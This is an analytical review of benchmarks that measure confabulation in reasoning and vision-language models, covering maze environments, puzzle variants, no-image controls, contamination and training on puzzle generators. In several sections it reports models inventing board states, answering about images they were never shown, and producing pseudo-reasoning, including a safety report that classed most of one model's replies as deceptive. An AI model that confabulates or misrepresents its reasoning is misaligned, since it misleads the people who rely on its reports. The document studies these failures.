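*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* presents the interactive mazes from November 2026, where models failed every maze that had a switch. The model sees pictures of the whole maze and chooses one action per turn. Designers can add or remove keys and doors, switches and gates, decoys, and chains of these without changing the drawing style, actions or scoring, so if adding a switch lowers the score, the switch is probably the cause.

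A breadth-first search serves as an exact oracle, a program that knows the fewest actions needed to finish from any state. If *d*(*s*) is that number for state *s*, a model that starts in state *s*₀ and stops in state *s*ₜ earns

progress = 1 − *d*(*s*ₜ) / *d*(*s*₀).

Opening the right door reduces *d*, so it counts as progress even if the model never reaches the goal. A model that is next to the goal but separated from it by a locked gate gets little credit.

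| Model | Mazes solved, of 50 | Average progress | Forward moves that hit a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0.14 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0.18 | 52% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0.18 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0.34 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0.45 | 7% |

The first three models together succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts. Much of their difficulty was in reading the picture. In a preliminary experiment on 15 other mazes, they succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when given the picture and a text description of the current state, but in 5 with the picture alone. The researchers used the harder, picture-only version for the main test because they wanted models to work out what each action had done by comparing pictures.

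The two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely walked into walls, so they seem to track their position correctly. They succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts, all on the 15 mazes without a switch. To work a switch, a model only has to stand on it and use the "toggle" action. GPT-6 Astra instead tried to pick up switches 63 times and aimed 66 toggles at gates as if they were doors. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pick up switches 108 times. Both models had found the relevant objects in the picture but apparently applied the wrong rule for using them.

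The researchers conclude that models fail to discover what an unfamiliar object does, but one of their own results complicates this. In the preliminary experiment, explaining every mechanism to the three older models didn't help. They solved 25 of 45 attempts with the explanation and 27 without it. That experiment used other mazes and included the text description, so it doesn't settle the question for Astra and Opus 5.5. Explaining the switch to them in the picture-only version would settle it. The researchers plan a text-only version of the mazes, which would show how much of the failure comes from misreading the image.

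### Can a model find the flaw in an argument?

Another way to separate the two causes is to give the model most of the reasoning and ask it to check the steps. *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses 1,027 pictured puzzles from Chinese civil service exams, each with a correct step-by-step solution and a corrupted copy. OpenAI's o3 made each copy by introducing one error at a random step and rewriting the later steps to fit. The tested model has to solve the puzzle in one task and identify the first wrong step in the other. The benchmark has no exact verifier, but independent annotators agreed with the stated location of the error in 438 of 473 audited cases.

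The 23 models solved between 21.0% and 36.3% of the puzzles and located between 17.5% and 60.9% of the errors. Gemma 3-27B was the worst at solving puzzles but the second best at finding errors. The rank correlation between solving puzzles and finding errors was only 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

The correlation is weak support for Qian and colleagues' view that solving and checking are different skills, though that view may be correct. Most of the models solved puzzles at close to the rate of random guessing, so their ranking on that task is partly due to chance, which lowers any correlation. With 23 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.65.

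The best solver, Qwen 3.5-VL-9B, missed the error in flawed solutions to 41.4% of all puzzles and 39.7% of the puzzles it had solved. It was only slightly better at spotting a flawed solution when it had solved the puzzle itself. Guessing may partly explain this, since the model probably solved some of the puzzles by luck.

The models found some kinds of error much more often than others. On average, they located 57.8% of unjustified extrapolations, which a reader can catch within one step, but 37.6% of the cases in which correct steps led to a wrong conclusion. They located 28.7% of the errors in which two steps were swapped. A model that checks its own work might therefore catch a false claim about one square but miss that its conclusion doesn't follow.

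An earlier study, *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap between answers and explanations. It gave o1-preview, a 2024 model, 6-by-6 Sudokus as text, and the model solved 65% of a set of 20. Two people rated whether each explanation justified the solution. Of their 40 ratings, only 2 were yes and another 21 were "maybe". About a third of the solutions were wrong and so couldn't be justified, but the ratings were poor even allowing for that. The model often named the right digit without giving a reason. Such explanations are little use for diagnosis, because they don't show whether the model deduced the digit or guessed it.

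### Does longer reasoning help?

More reasoning should reduce planning errors more than errors in reading the image, and the results on picture mazes fit this well. As GPT-5.5's reasoning effort rose from none to low to medium, the number of mazes it solved rose from 15 to 92 to 96. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 at low effort and 29 at medium, since extra planning doesn't help when the model has misread the maze. Reasoning also reduced false claims that impossible mazes had a way out. GPT-5.4 made this claim for 25 of 28 impossible mazes without reasoning, and for five or six at medium effort.

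The results from *HalluWorld*, which presents its boards as text, are more surprising. Liu and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off:

| Error rate, off → on | Gridworld perception | Gridworld causal | Chess perception | Chess causal | Chess memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% | 28.0% → 22.7% | 50.0% → 48.0% | 29.2% → 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% | 33.3% → 10.7% | 49.0% → 44.0% | 31.3% → 8.3% |
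| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% → 0.4% | 24.5% → 25.3% | 47.3% → 0.0% | 43.0% → 1.0% | 85.4% → 0.0% |

In chess, reasoning helped all three models, and it helped GPT-5.5 enormously. Part of the gain came from having more tokens to work with, because models without reasoning had only 256 for their whole answer. In the gridworlds, the two Claude models read the scene better with reasoning but predicted the consequences of actions worse.

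Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting an open-ended future gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states. If so, errors should keep rising as reasoning gets longer. Sonnet's causal error rate rose from 19.7% to 25.0% at the lowest reasoning setting, but only to 27.1% at the highest. GPT-5.5's stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every setting. The effect may therefore be specific to these Claude models.

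The increase in Opus 4.6's causal errors must be concentrated in the three easier causal levels, in which the agent deals with fire, rising water or a choice of paths. The model's overall causal error rate rose by 5.1 points, but on the six hardest causal levels the largest rise was 4.1 points, and four of the six improved. Comparing the model's reasoning on the three easier levels step by step with the true states would show whether it invents intermediate states.

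Unfamiliar rules may also explain why reasoning helped more in chess than in the gridworlds, because calculation cannot supply a rule that the model has to infer. The interactive maze results fit this explanation, since extended reasoning raised the three older models' total in the preliminary experiment only from 27 to 30 out of 45.

Reasoning might also make a model less willing to admit that it doesn't know. In the benchmark's computer-terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 answered 80.8% of the uncertainty questions correctly without reasoning, 76.9% at medium effort, 84.3% at high effort and 78.6% at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues think reasoning mostly interferes with abstention here. But the tasks include only slightly more than 100 of these questions, so each percentage point is about one question, and the differences may be random.

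### Harder questions take longer

On the altered pictures of *VLMBias*, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning, to about 40%, and then fell. They conclude that "overthinking" harms accuracy. However, they didn't set or limit the length of the reasoning, and only grouped the answers by length afterwards. If a model reasons longer about harder questions, the answers with the longest reasoning will be wrong more often even when the extra reasoning helps.

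An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose long reasoning raises a model's accuracy by ten points on every question, from 60% to 70% on easy ones and from 10% to 20% on hard ones. The model answers 100 of each kind and usually saves long reasoning for the hard ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 90 | 10 | 54 + 1 | 55% |
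| Long reasoning | 10 | 90 | 7 + 18 | 25% |

Long reasoning looks 30 points worse, even though it helped with every kind of question. Something similar could easily happen in the benchmark, because it mixes subjects of very different difficulty, such as chess pieces and Go boards. The groups with the longest reasoning are also small, and the last one for o3 contains a single answer.

The fall could still be real. The maze and *HalluWorld* experiments avoid the problem by testing a model on the same questions at different effort settings, and in some cases more effort made the results worse. Nobody has published such a comparison for the altered pictures.

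As reasoning got longer, the models gave the familiar answer less often, even where accuracy was falling. Their errors shifted from reporting the usual board to miscounting the one shown. Vo and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads a model to consider more alternatives. A model could also reason for longer because it has noticed something odd about the board. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions. Forcing it to reason about those pictures would show whether it could have noticed the change.

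## Can memory or guesswork produce a good score?

A model can answer a question about a puzzle correctly without reading the board or working out the answer. The puzzle may have been in its training data, or the wording of the question may reveal the answer. The verifier accepts a correct answer however the model produced it, so a model with a high score may still make false statements about an unfamiliar board.

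Contamination is the presence in training data of test items, close variants of them, or the program that generates them. A question that a model can answer without its image causes similar trouble even when the training data is clean. Each of these problems can hide confabulation in one test and create it in another:

| What inflates the score | How it hides confabulation | How it can create confabulation |
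|---|---|---|
| Memorised instance | The model recalls the answer to a published puzzle | It gives the old answer to an altered version |
| Memorised standard form | Its assumptions about the usual board and rules happen to hold | It applies them to a board or rule that differs |
| Training on the same generator | It has learned regularities in that program's puzzles | It always offers a solution because every training puzzle had one |
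| Question answerable without the image | It gets the answer from the wording | It describes an imaginary picture to support the answer |

### Why fresh puzzles aren't enough

Testing a model on new instances rules out only the recall of memorised instances. The card game SET has about 7 × 10¹³ possible 12-card layouts, so if a model had seen a billion random layouts in training, a fresh deal would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of matching one of them.

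Some of those layouts are the same puzzle with different labels. Exchanging red and green on every card, for example, leaves all the sets in the same places. There are six ways to relabel the three values of each attribute and 24 ways to rearrange the four attributes, which makes 6⁴ × 24 = 31,104 ways to relabel a layout. That still leaves at least 2.3 billion layouts that differ in more than their labels, so memorizing them is not a realistic way to play.

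Fresh deals all follow the standard rule, however, so they can't show whether the model could apply a different one. They also come from the same program as the earlier deals. If that program discards the 3% of layouts with no set, so that every question has an answer, a model trained on its output can learn to always name three cards. It will then give a false solution when another tester deals a layout with no set.

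*HardcoreLogic*, the text benchmark that includes unsolvable puzzles, contains a regularity of this kind. The prompts for its impossible Tower of Hanoi puzzles include a sentence that allows disks to move only to the right. None of the solvable variants that Liang and colleagues describe has that restriction. A model trained on puzzles from this program could learn to answer "unsolvable" whenever the sentence appears, however the disks are arranged. Some of the impossible Skyscraper puzzles have a similar giveaway. A clue at one end of a column forces the clue at the other end to be 1, but the puzzle gives a larger number there.

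Fresh puzzles are still useful because they can show that a model did not rely on memorised instances. Liang and colleagues generated new Hitori puzzles with the same rules and grid sizes as an existing set. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 91.0% of the old four-by-four puzzles and 90.5% of the new ones. On five-by-five grids, it solved 81.5% of the old puzzles and 84.0% of the new ones. If it had memorised the old puzzles, or learned patterns peculiar to the old generator, its score should have fallen. The scores of the much smaller Qwen3-8B did fall, by 5.5 and 8 points, but the new puzzles also require the player to shade more cells, which may be harder for a weak model.

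### Bigger grids, new symbols and new rules

*HardcoreLogic* mainly tests whether models depend on the standard form of a game. Liang and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,389 ordinary puzzles from ten games and on altered ones, all posed as text. Every model did worse on the altered puzzles, and Kimi K2's score fell the most.

To estimate how much each kind of change contributed, they fitted a weighted linear regression for each game, using the results of the open models:

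accuracy = *b* + *k*₁(larger search) + *k*₂(tighter constraints) + *k*₃(new form) + *k*₄(new rule)

Each bracket equals 1 if the puzzle has that change and 0 if it doesn't. The constant *b* is the fitted accuracy on ordinary puzzles, and each *k* is the gain or loss in percentage points from one kind of change. Variants with more puzzles count for more. The formula assumes that the effects of two changes simply add up. For Sudoku and Minesweeper, the estimates were:

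| Change | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| Larger search | −39.06 (more blanks, or a 16-by-16 grid) | −25.46 (more mines, or a 12-by-12 grid) |
| New form | −23.11 (irregular regions, or letters for digits) | −0.09 (letters for digits) |
| New rule | −13.95 (extra constraints, such as on the diagonals) | −29.60 (numbers count clusters of touching mines) |

Liang and colleagues conclude from the overall drop in scores that models rely heavily on memorised stereotypes. The largest effects don't support that conclusion, because they come from making the puzzles harder, which also lowers the score of a solver that doesn't rely on memory.

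Binario had the biggest loss from larger searches in the study, at 74 points. The reported search spaces imply that a typical ordinary puzzle had 6 empty cells and a typical altered one had 47. Suppose a solver has memorised nothing, fills each cell correctly 99% of the time and makes independent errors. It would still complete 94% of the puzzles with 6 empty cells but only 62% of those with 47.

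Changing the symbols gives better evidence because the logic stays the same. If a Minesweeper board uses A for 1 and B for 2, every deduction still holds, so a large drop in score would suggest that the model depended on the usual appearance. The drop was 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the model did not depend on appearance, but it could still have translated the letters back into digits and applied a memorised method.

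The Sudoku figure for new forms is harder to interpret because it combines two changes, replacing digits with letters and replacing the usual square blocks with irregular regions. Liang and colleagues report that letters alone had only a minor effect and attribute the loss mainly to the irregular regions. These regions change more than the symbols, because the model has to trace their outlines in a grid of typed characters and different cells now constrain each other. The estimate is also unstable. The loss from new forms rose from 23 points to 52 when the researchers refitted the regression using only puzzles with one kind of change.

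New rules can reveal a model's habits, but they often also make a puzzle harder. The Sudokus with an extra rule needed several solutions under the ordinary rules and only one under the new ones, so the generator had to leave more cells blank.

Minesweeper provides a better comparison. Normally, each number is the count of neighbouring mines. Under the new rule, it is the count of clusters, so three neighbouring mines that touch each other produce a 1. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points under this rule, even though the boards have extra clues and a slightly smaller search space than ordinary ones, and a solver program needs fewer branching decisions to solve them.

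This is the study's best evidence that models apply a familiar rule where it no longer holds, but it isn't conclusive. A language model may find it difficult to work out which mines touch even if it has accepted the new rule. A program could separate the two explanations by counting the wrong answers that fit the numbers under the ordinary rule. For the Sudokus, it could count the grids that break only the extra rule. These counts would serve the same purpose as the bias rate on altered chessboards.

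The errors often included invented facts. Liang and colleagues collected 50 wrong answers to altered puzzles from each of four models and had three language models classify the errors. A fabricated fact or logical relationship in the reasoning was the main error in 24% of MiniMax-M1's wrong answers and 58% of Kimi K2's, with the other two models in between. The three judges agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

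Guesswork can also raise a score when a puzzle has many valid answers. In Skyscraper, hiding some clues should make deduction harder, but it also lets more grids count as correct. On six-by-six puzzles, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 1.85% to 5.00% when clues were missing. Liang and colleagues suggest that models guess when deduction fails. Two other models solved no puzzles with either full or missing clues, so the only evidence for the effect is a gain of a few percentage points in one model.

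### A famous puzzle with new words

Logic-grid puzzles provide the clearest case of a memorised answer. In the "Einstein" puzzle, the player uses clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" to work out who lives in each of five houses and what pet, drink and so on each resident has. Many websites print the puzzle with its solution.

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, reworded this puzzle and the closely related "Zebra" puzzle without changing their logic. They translated each clue into symbols, so that the coffee clue became A = B, and then replaced the symbols with different words. Some versions kept the categories but changed the items, such as yellow to azure. Others replaced up to five whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies. Every version should be about equally hard for a solver that reasons from the clues.

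GPT-4o filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced all five categories, or every item within the usual categories, its accuracy fell to about 20% of the cells, the same as random placement. The deductions are identical, so added complexity can't explain the drop.

DeepSeek-R1 did better, staying accurate with up to two new categories before declining. In partly altered puzzles, it filled the unaltered rows perfectly and made mistakes only in the altered ones. The clues link the rows, so if the model were deducing its answers, its mistakes should not be limited to the rows with new words. This suggests that it recalled the familiar rows.

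Memory hid the models' weakness on the original puzzle and probably led them to false solutions on the altered ones. Beyer and Reed found what they call pseudo-reasoning in 78% of the wrong GPT answers they examined. These answers used words such as "therefore" to connect premises to conclusions that didn't follow. A reader who judged the explanations only by their tone would miss the errors.

On the Zebra puzzle, most models did better on a version with simpler, more uniform phrasing than on the text found online, so they weren't just matching a passage word for word. Each model also had only three attempts at each kind of alteration, and R1's good average on one kind came from a single success. The experiment shows that memorisation can account for nearly all of a perfect score. It doesn't show that this happens in current models, because GPT-4o and R1 are now old and stronger reasoners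 may solve the reworded puzzles without any help from memory.

It also fits the null result for letters in Minesweeper. Rewording the Einstein puzzle can keep a model from recalling its famous answer, but a generated Minesweeper board has no such answer to recall.

### Good scores with no picture

An image test has a further weakness, because a model may not need the image. In *Mirage*, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. That figure is an average of what Asadi and colleagues call the mirage score:

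mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

The six benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. None of them is a game test, and the medical ones had the highest scores.

The mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, doesn't subtract lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing would earn 20%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the mirage score to 57%, which is still high. The correction matters more for yes/no questions. A model that scored 50% by guessing without images and 70% with them would also have a mirage score of 71%, but the correction would lower it to 0%.

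To clean a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image. The results were drastic:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% |

If three models guessed independently on a five-option question, at least one would be right with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The procedure would therefore remove almost half the questions from a sound benchmark, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of the questions can be answered from their text alone. Chance doesn't fully explain the results, though, since each model scored 32–45% on MicroVQA without the images, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

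Cleaning also makes the remaining questions unusually difficult. After cleaning, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, no better than guessing. By design, the remaining questions are those the model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its earlier answers when shown the image can score below chance. Asadi and colleagues rightly use the cleaned scores to compare the three models, not as absolute measures. A less strict procedure would ask each question several times with the options reordered, and remove only those that a model reliably answers correctly without the image.

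One of their experiments shows how much a model can learn from a question writer's habits. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations for X-rays it could not see. Its base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. A puzzle generator could also produce patterns that let a model score well without solving the puzzles, even if every test puzzle is new.

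### How to run a test without images

The wording of a no-image control affects its result. Testers often tell the model that the picture is missing and ask for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they asked the original question and left out the picture without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, the original wording gave higher scores in 23 of 30 subjects. Asking for a guess can therefore understate how much of the ordinary score comes from the text.

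Their benchmark prompts named the dataset and, for the multiple-choice sets, required an answer. Naming the dataset raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where they tested this, possibly because the model had learned patterns specific to those datasets, perhaps from leaked test questions. Requiring an answer makes the no-image control less informative about confabulation, because the model can't say that the picture is missing and still follow the instructions. A tester should run the control once with the ordinary prompt, to measure leakage, and once with abstention allowed, to see whether the model says that the picture is missing.

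OpenAI ran a test of the second kind for its 2025 safety report on GPT-5 by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its graders classified 87% of replies from o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI uses "deception" for a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. "Confabulation" is the safer word, because answering without the image doesn't by itself show an intent to deceive.

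The improvement came directly from training in which OpenAI gave GPT-5 requests with important content removed, including questions about absent images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. Developers can therefore greatly reduce this kind of confabulation. But because the test closely resembled the training, it is weak evidence of whether GPT-5 accurately describes pictures it does receive. The training also didn't eliminate the behaviour, since Asadi and colleagues print a report in which GPT-5 found no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray it had not been given.

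A benchmark can also pass a no-image control and still require very little looking. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE and two other benchmarks. Without images, all seven fell to near chance, unlike the leading models in the mirage study. The questions probably explain much of the difference, since a detailed medical question can strongly hint at its answer, while "Is there a dog in the image?" gives little hint.

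Yet the same models' scores fell surprisingly little when the researchers blacked out much of a picture or mixed it with noise. On POPE, two of the models lost only about three percentage points after the researchers discarded 75% of the units that encode the picture. In a stricter test, Lan and colleagues replaced the object in question with an unrelated one, so the right answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time, apparently because the rest of the scene made the original object likely. When the researchers removed the image entirely and added "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models never chose "unknown".

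In game tests, a no-image control would not reveal that a model answers from memory once it recognises the game. Without a picture, the model can't tell whether "How many rows are there on this board?" refers to chess or Go, so it will do badly. With even a blurred picture of a chessboard, it can answer "8" from memory.

Exact verifiers make better controls easy to build. A program can remove a queen from a position, redraw the board and ask the same yes-or-no question about that square in both pictures. If the model gets credit only when both answers are right, always answering "yes" scores zero and random guessing averages 25%. Running LVLM-Playground's transcription task without pictures would help show whether the three models with identical chess scores were returning a stock board.

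### When the test becomes the training

Puzzle generators are useful for training as well as testing because they can produce unlimited puzzles that are marked automatically. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a puzzle, a verifier scores the attempt, and training makes the kinds of answers that succeed more likely. Researchers built Enigmata, a 2025 collection of synthetic puzzles that programs can verify, to improve logical reasoning at scale. Eight of the ten games in *HardcoreLogic* come from Enigmata.

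Training a model on a million Sudokus is legitimate. It may reduce the model's false claims about Sudoku, which helps users who want Sudokus solved. But the model's Sudoku score is no longer useful as a sample of how it behaves on problems it hasn't practised. Testing it on new puzzles from the training generator doesn't fix this, because they are the same kind of puzzle it practised.

This also affects how to interpret *HardcoreLogic*. If a model had trained on Enigmata's puzzles, part of its drop in score could come from the switch to a different generator rather than from an unfamiliar rule. The steady Hitori scores are evidence against this for gpt-oss-120b in one game, but developers seldom disclose enough about their training data to settle the other cases. Liang and colleagues have published their puzzles and code and recommend the pipeline for producing training data, so its irregular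 Sudokus and mine clusters may be familiar to future models.

The reward can create confabulation as well. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a false solution costs *c* points. If the model's guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which beats abstaining whenever *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, even a one-in-a-million guess pays better than "I found none". With a penalty of 1 point, guessing pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. A generator that includes impossible puzzles and rewards the model for identifying them can teach a better habit, although the model may then learn how that generator makes puzzles impossible. The extra sentence in the Tower of Hanoi prompts would be an easy cue to learn.

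### Safeguards and what they miss

Keeping the generator private stops developers from training on its exact output, and Asadi and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are private or change regularly. But a model can still draw on standard forms it has memorised, such as chess, when the generator is secret. A private generator may also resemble a public one so closely that training on the public one is enough to score well. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the puzzles for mistakes. Lawsen could identify the impossible River Crossing puzzles only because the Apple group had published its settings. A reasonable compromise is to publish old versions of the generator and keep the current one private.

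Held-out rules, which a tester invents and keeps out of public material, make it harder to succeed with a memorised method. They work best when a solver program confirms that the new puzzles are no harder than the old ones, as with the mine clusters. Even then, a puzzle that is easy for a solver may be hard for a language model, so the tester should count how many wrong answers would have been right under the usual rule. Each rule is also useful as a test for only a short time, because publishing the results in useful detail reveals it.

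No-image controls are easy enough to include in every picture benchmark. They detect answers that leak through the wording or through predictable answer patterns, provided the tester compares the score with chance. They can't detect a model that identifies the game from the picture and fills in the rest from memory. HalluWorld's random continuations reduce that risk for chess positions by moving them away from known games, but a model could still give the number of rows from memory because a chessboard always has eight.

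Altered boards test directly for recitation, because the familiar answer is wrong. But a model trained on published alterations may learn to report changes that aren't there, such as a missing pawn on a board that has all sixteen. A test therefore needs ordinary boards mixed in with the altered ones, just as a test of impossible puzzles needs solvable ones. The tester also has to keep changing which detail is altered, since a model that has learned to count the rows of a chessboard may still answer from memory that the bottom-right square is light when it has been changed to dark.

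## Does truthfulness in games predict honesty elsewhere?

Game scores matter mainly as evidence of how models behave in other work, such as reading a log file or checking a calculation. They are useful evidence if models that confabulate less in games also confabulate less elsewhere. They would be even more useful if training on verified games reduced confabulation in other tasks. Whether either result would count as honesty is a separate question.

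### The same models on boards and in terminals

*HalluWorld* allows the most direct comparison because Liu and colleagues tested the same models on gridworlds, chess and computer terminals, all presented as text. The terminal questions use 132 recorded sessions in which GPT-4o-mini typed commands to work on 110 software tasks. They chose GPT-4o-mini because weak models make more varied mistakes. The tested model reads the record of a session, up to 60,000 characters long, and answers a question about it in a fixed format, such as whether a command succeeded. Of the 529 questions, 187 check whether the model repeats an outdated value, and 107 check whether it gives a definite answer when the record doesn't contain one.

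Thirteen models answered all three sets of questions:

| Error rate | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 7.4% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 7.7% | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.1% | 18.7% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5 | 14.3% | 56.9% | 26.3% |
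| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21.5% | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.3% | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |

The DeepSeek model may be a slightly different version in the gridworlds, but leaving it out barely changes the comparison.

Models that make fewer errors in the games also tend to make fewer in the terminal. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

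ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For gridworlds and the terminal, the squared differences add up to 50, so ρ = 1 − 300/2,184 = 0.86. For chess and the terminal they add up to 71.5, and ρ = 0.80. Kimi K2.6 alone contributes 36 to each sum, because it ranks seventh in both games and last in the terminal.

These correlations are high, but much of the agreement comes from the difference between models that reasoned before answering and those that did not. The six that reasoned take the first six places in all three rankings. This split alone would produce an average correlation of 0.75 even if the order within each group were random. Among the seven models that did not reason, the correlation with the terminal is 0.21 for gridworlds and −0.13 for chess. Excluding Kimi K2.6 raises these figures to 0.94 and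 0.39, which mostly shows that seven models are too few to establish much.

Part of the gap between reasoning models and the others comes from the test's settings. In the terminal, reasoning models could write about 16,000 tokens per question, while the others could write only 256. Liu and colleagues accept that the gap is therefore an upper bound on the true difference in ability.

Games are a poor guide to a model's honesty elsewhere when its reasoning is switched on or off. GPT-5.5 without reasoning was wrong on 48.3% of the chess questions, worse than Kimi K2.6, but on only 13.6% of the terminal questions, better than every other model in the table except o3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning at the medium setting halved the chess errors, from 39.7% to 19.8%, but reduced the terminal errors only from 20.8% to 17.8%. Its gridworld errors rose slightly, from 7.2% to 7.7%.

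General ability could also explain the correlations. Strong models do better on almost any test, so two tests can agree closely even if they measure only general ability. If a measure of general ability had a correlation of 0.9 with both the gridworld and the terminal scores, ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between the two, which is close to the observed figures. The gridworld rankings also have a correlation of 0.86 with the chess rankings, so the gridworlds predict the terminal results about as well as they predict results in another game.

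To show that games predict confabulation in particular, a tester would have to compare models of similar ability with equal token budgets, and count false claims separately from abstentions and unfinished answers. *HalluWorld* counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so its table can't be used for this comparison.

### Rankings carry over better than error rates

*HalluWorld* has five kinds of question, so its results can show whether a particular weakness carries over from one environment to another. The table compares GPT-5.5's error rates and gives the rank correlation between gridworlds and the terminal for all 13 models.

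| Kind of question | GPT-5.5, gridworlds | GPT-5.5, terminal | Rank correlation, 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.82 |
| Memory | 5.9% | 2.8% | 0.80 |
| Causal prediction | 25.3% | 0.9% | 0.48 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | 23.1% | 0.75 |
| Compound | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.84 |

GPT-5.5's worst category in the gridworlds is tied for its best in the terminal, and its best category in the gridworlds is its worst in the terminal. The causal errors in the gridworlds may come from unfamiliar rules, whereas the terminal questions are about commands that appeared many times in the models' training data.

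The uncertainty questions matter more for confabulation because the correct reply is that the answer can't be determined. GPT-5.5 failed to say so on about one in a thousand gridworld questions and nearly one in four terminal questions. Other models' error rates rose sharply too, from zero to 33.7% for GLM-5 and from 0.5% to 47.1% for GPT-4o. In the gridworld, an agent that has never entered a sealed room plainly can't know what is inside. In a terminal session with tens of thousands of characters of output, a model has to notice that a particular fact never appears, and the output often contains a plausible substitute.

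Some of these errors could come from the answer key, which a language model helped write. GPT-5.5 and o3 each missed about 24 of the uncertainty questions (23.1%). If they missed mostly the same ones, a person should check whether those questions are unanswerable.

Even so, the models rank in a fairly similar order on uncertainty questions in the two settings. A gridworld score can therefore help someone choose between two models, but it is a very poor estimate of how often either model will claim to know something it can't.

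### From impossible puzzles to flawed mathematics

Models that recognise impossible puzzles can still miss a contradiction in a mathematics problem. Gemini 3 Pro identified at least 90% of each kind of impossible puzzle in the text dataset *UnsolvableQA*. The dataset also includes problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and Peng and colleagues used a language model to plant contradictions in some of them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95.0% of the sound problems, more than DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.1 at low effort, but it identified only 21.2% of the 47 contradictory ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 40.3% and GPT-5.1 identified 42.5%.

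One of the altered problems shows how this can happen. In the original, *N* is the greatest four-digit number such that changing any one of its digits to 1 gives a multiple of 7. That number is 5694, since 1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691 are all multiples of 7. Dividing 5694 by 1000 gives the quotient *Q* = 5 and the remainder *R* = 694, so the answer, *Q* + *R*, is 699. The altered version adds the condition that *N* and *Q* + *R* leave the same remainder when divided by 7, which is false because 5694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6. A model that recalls the original problem, or never uses the added condition, will answer 699. In a sealed maze, by contrast, a model runs into the obstacle while searching for a route.

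In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar skill on harder material, again as text. They commissioned new problems from mathematicians for a benchmark and kept 99 that reviewers had rejected for containing a contradiction, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer. A model gets credit on these only if it identifies the flaw. Each of the 11 models attempted every problem three times.

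| Model | Hard sound problems solved | Flaws identified, average attempt | Flaws identified at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
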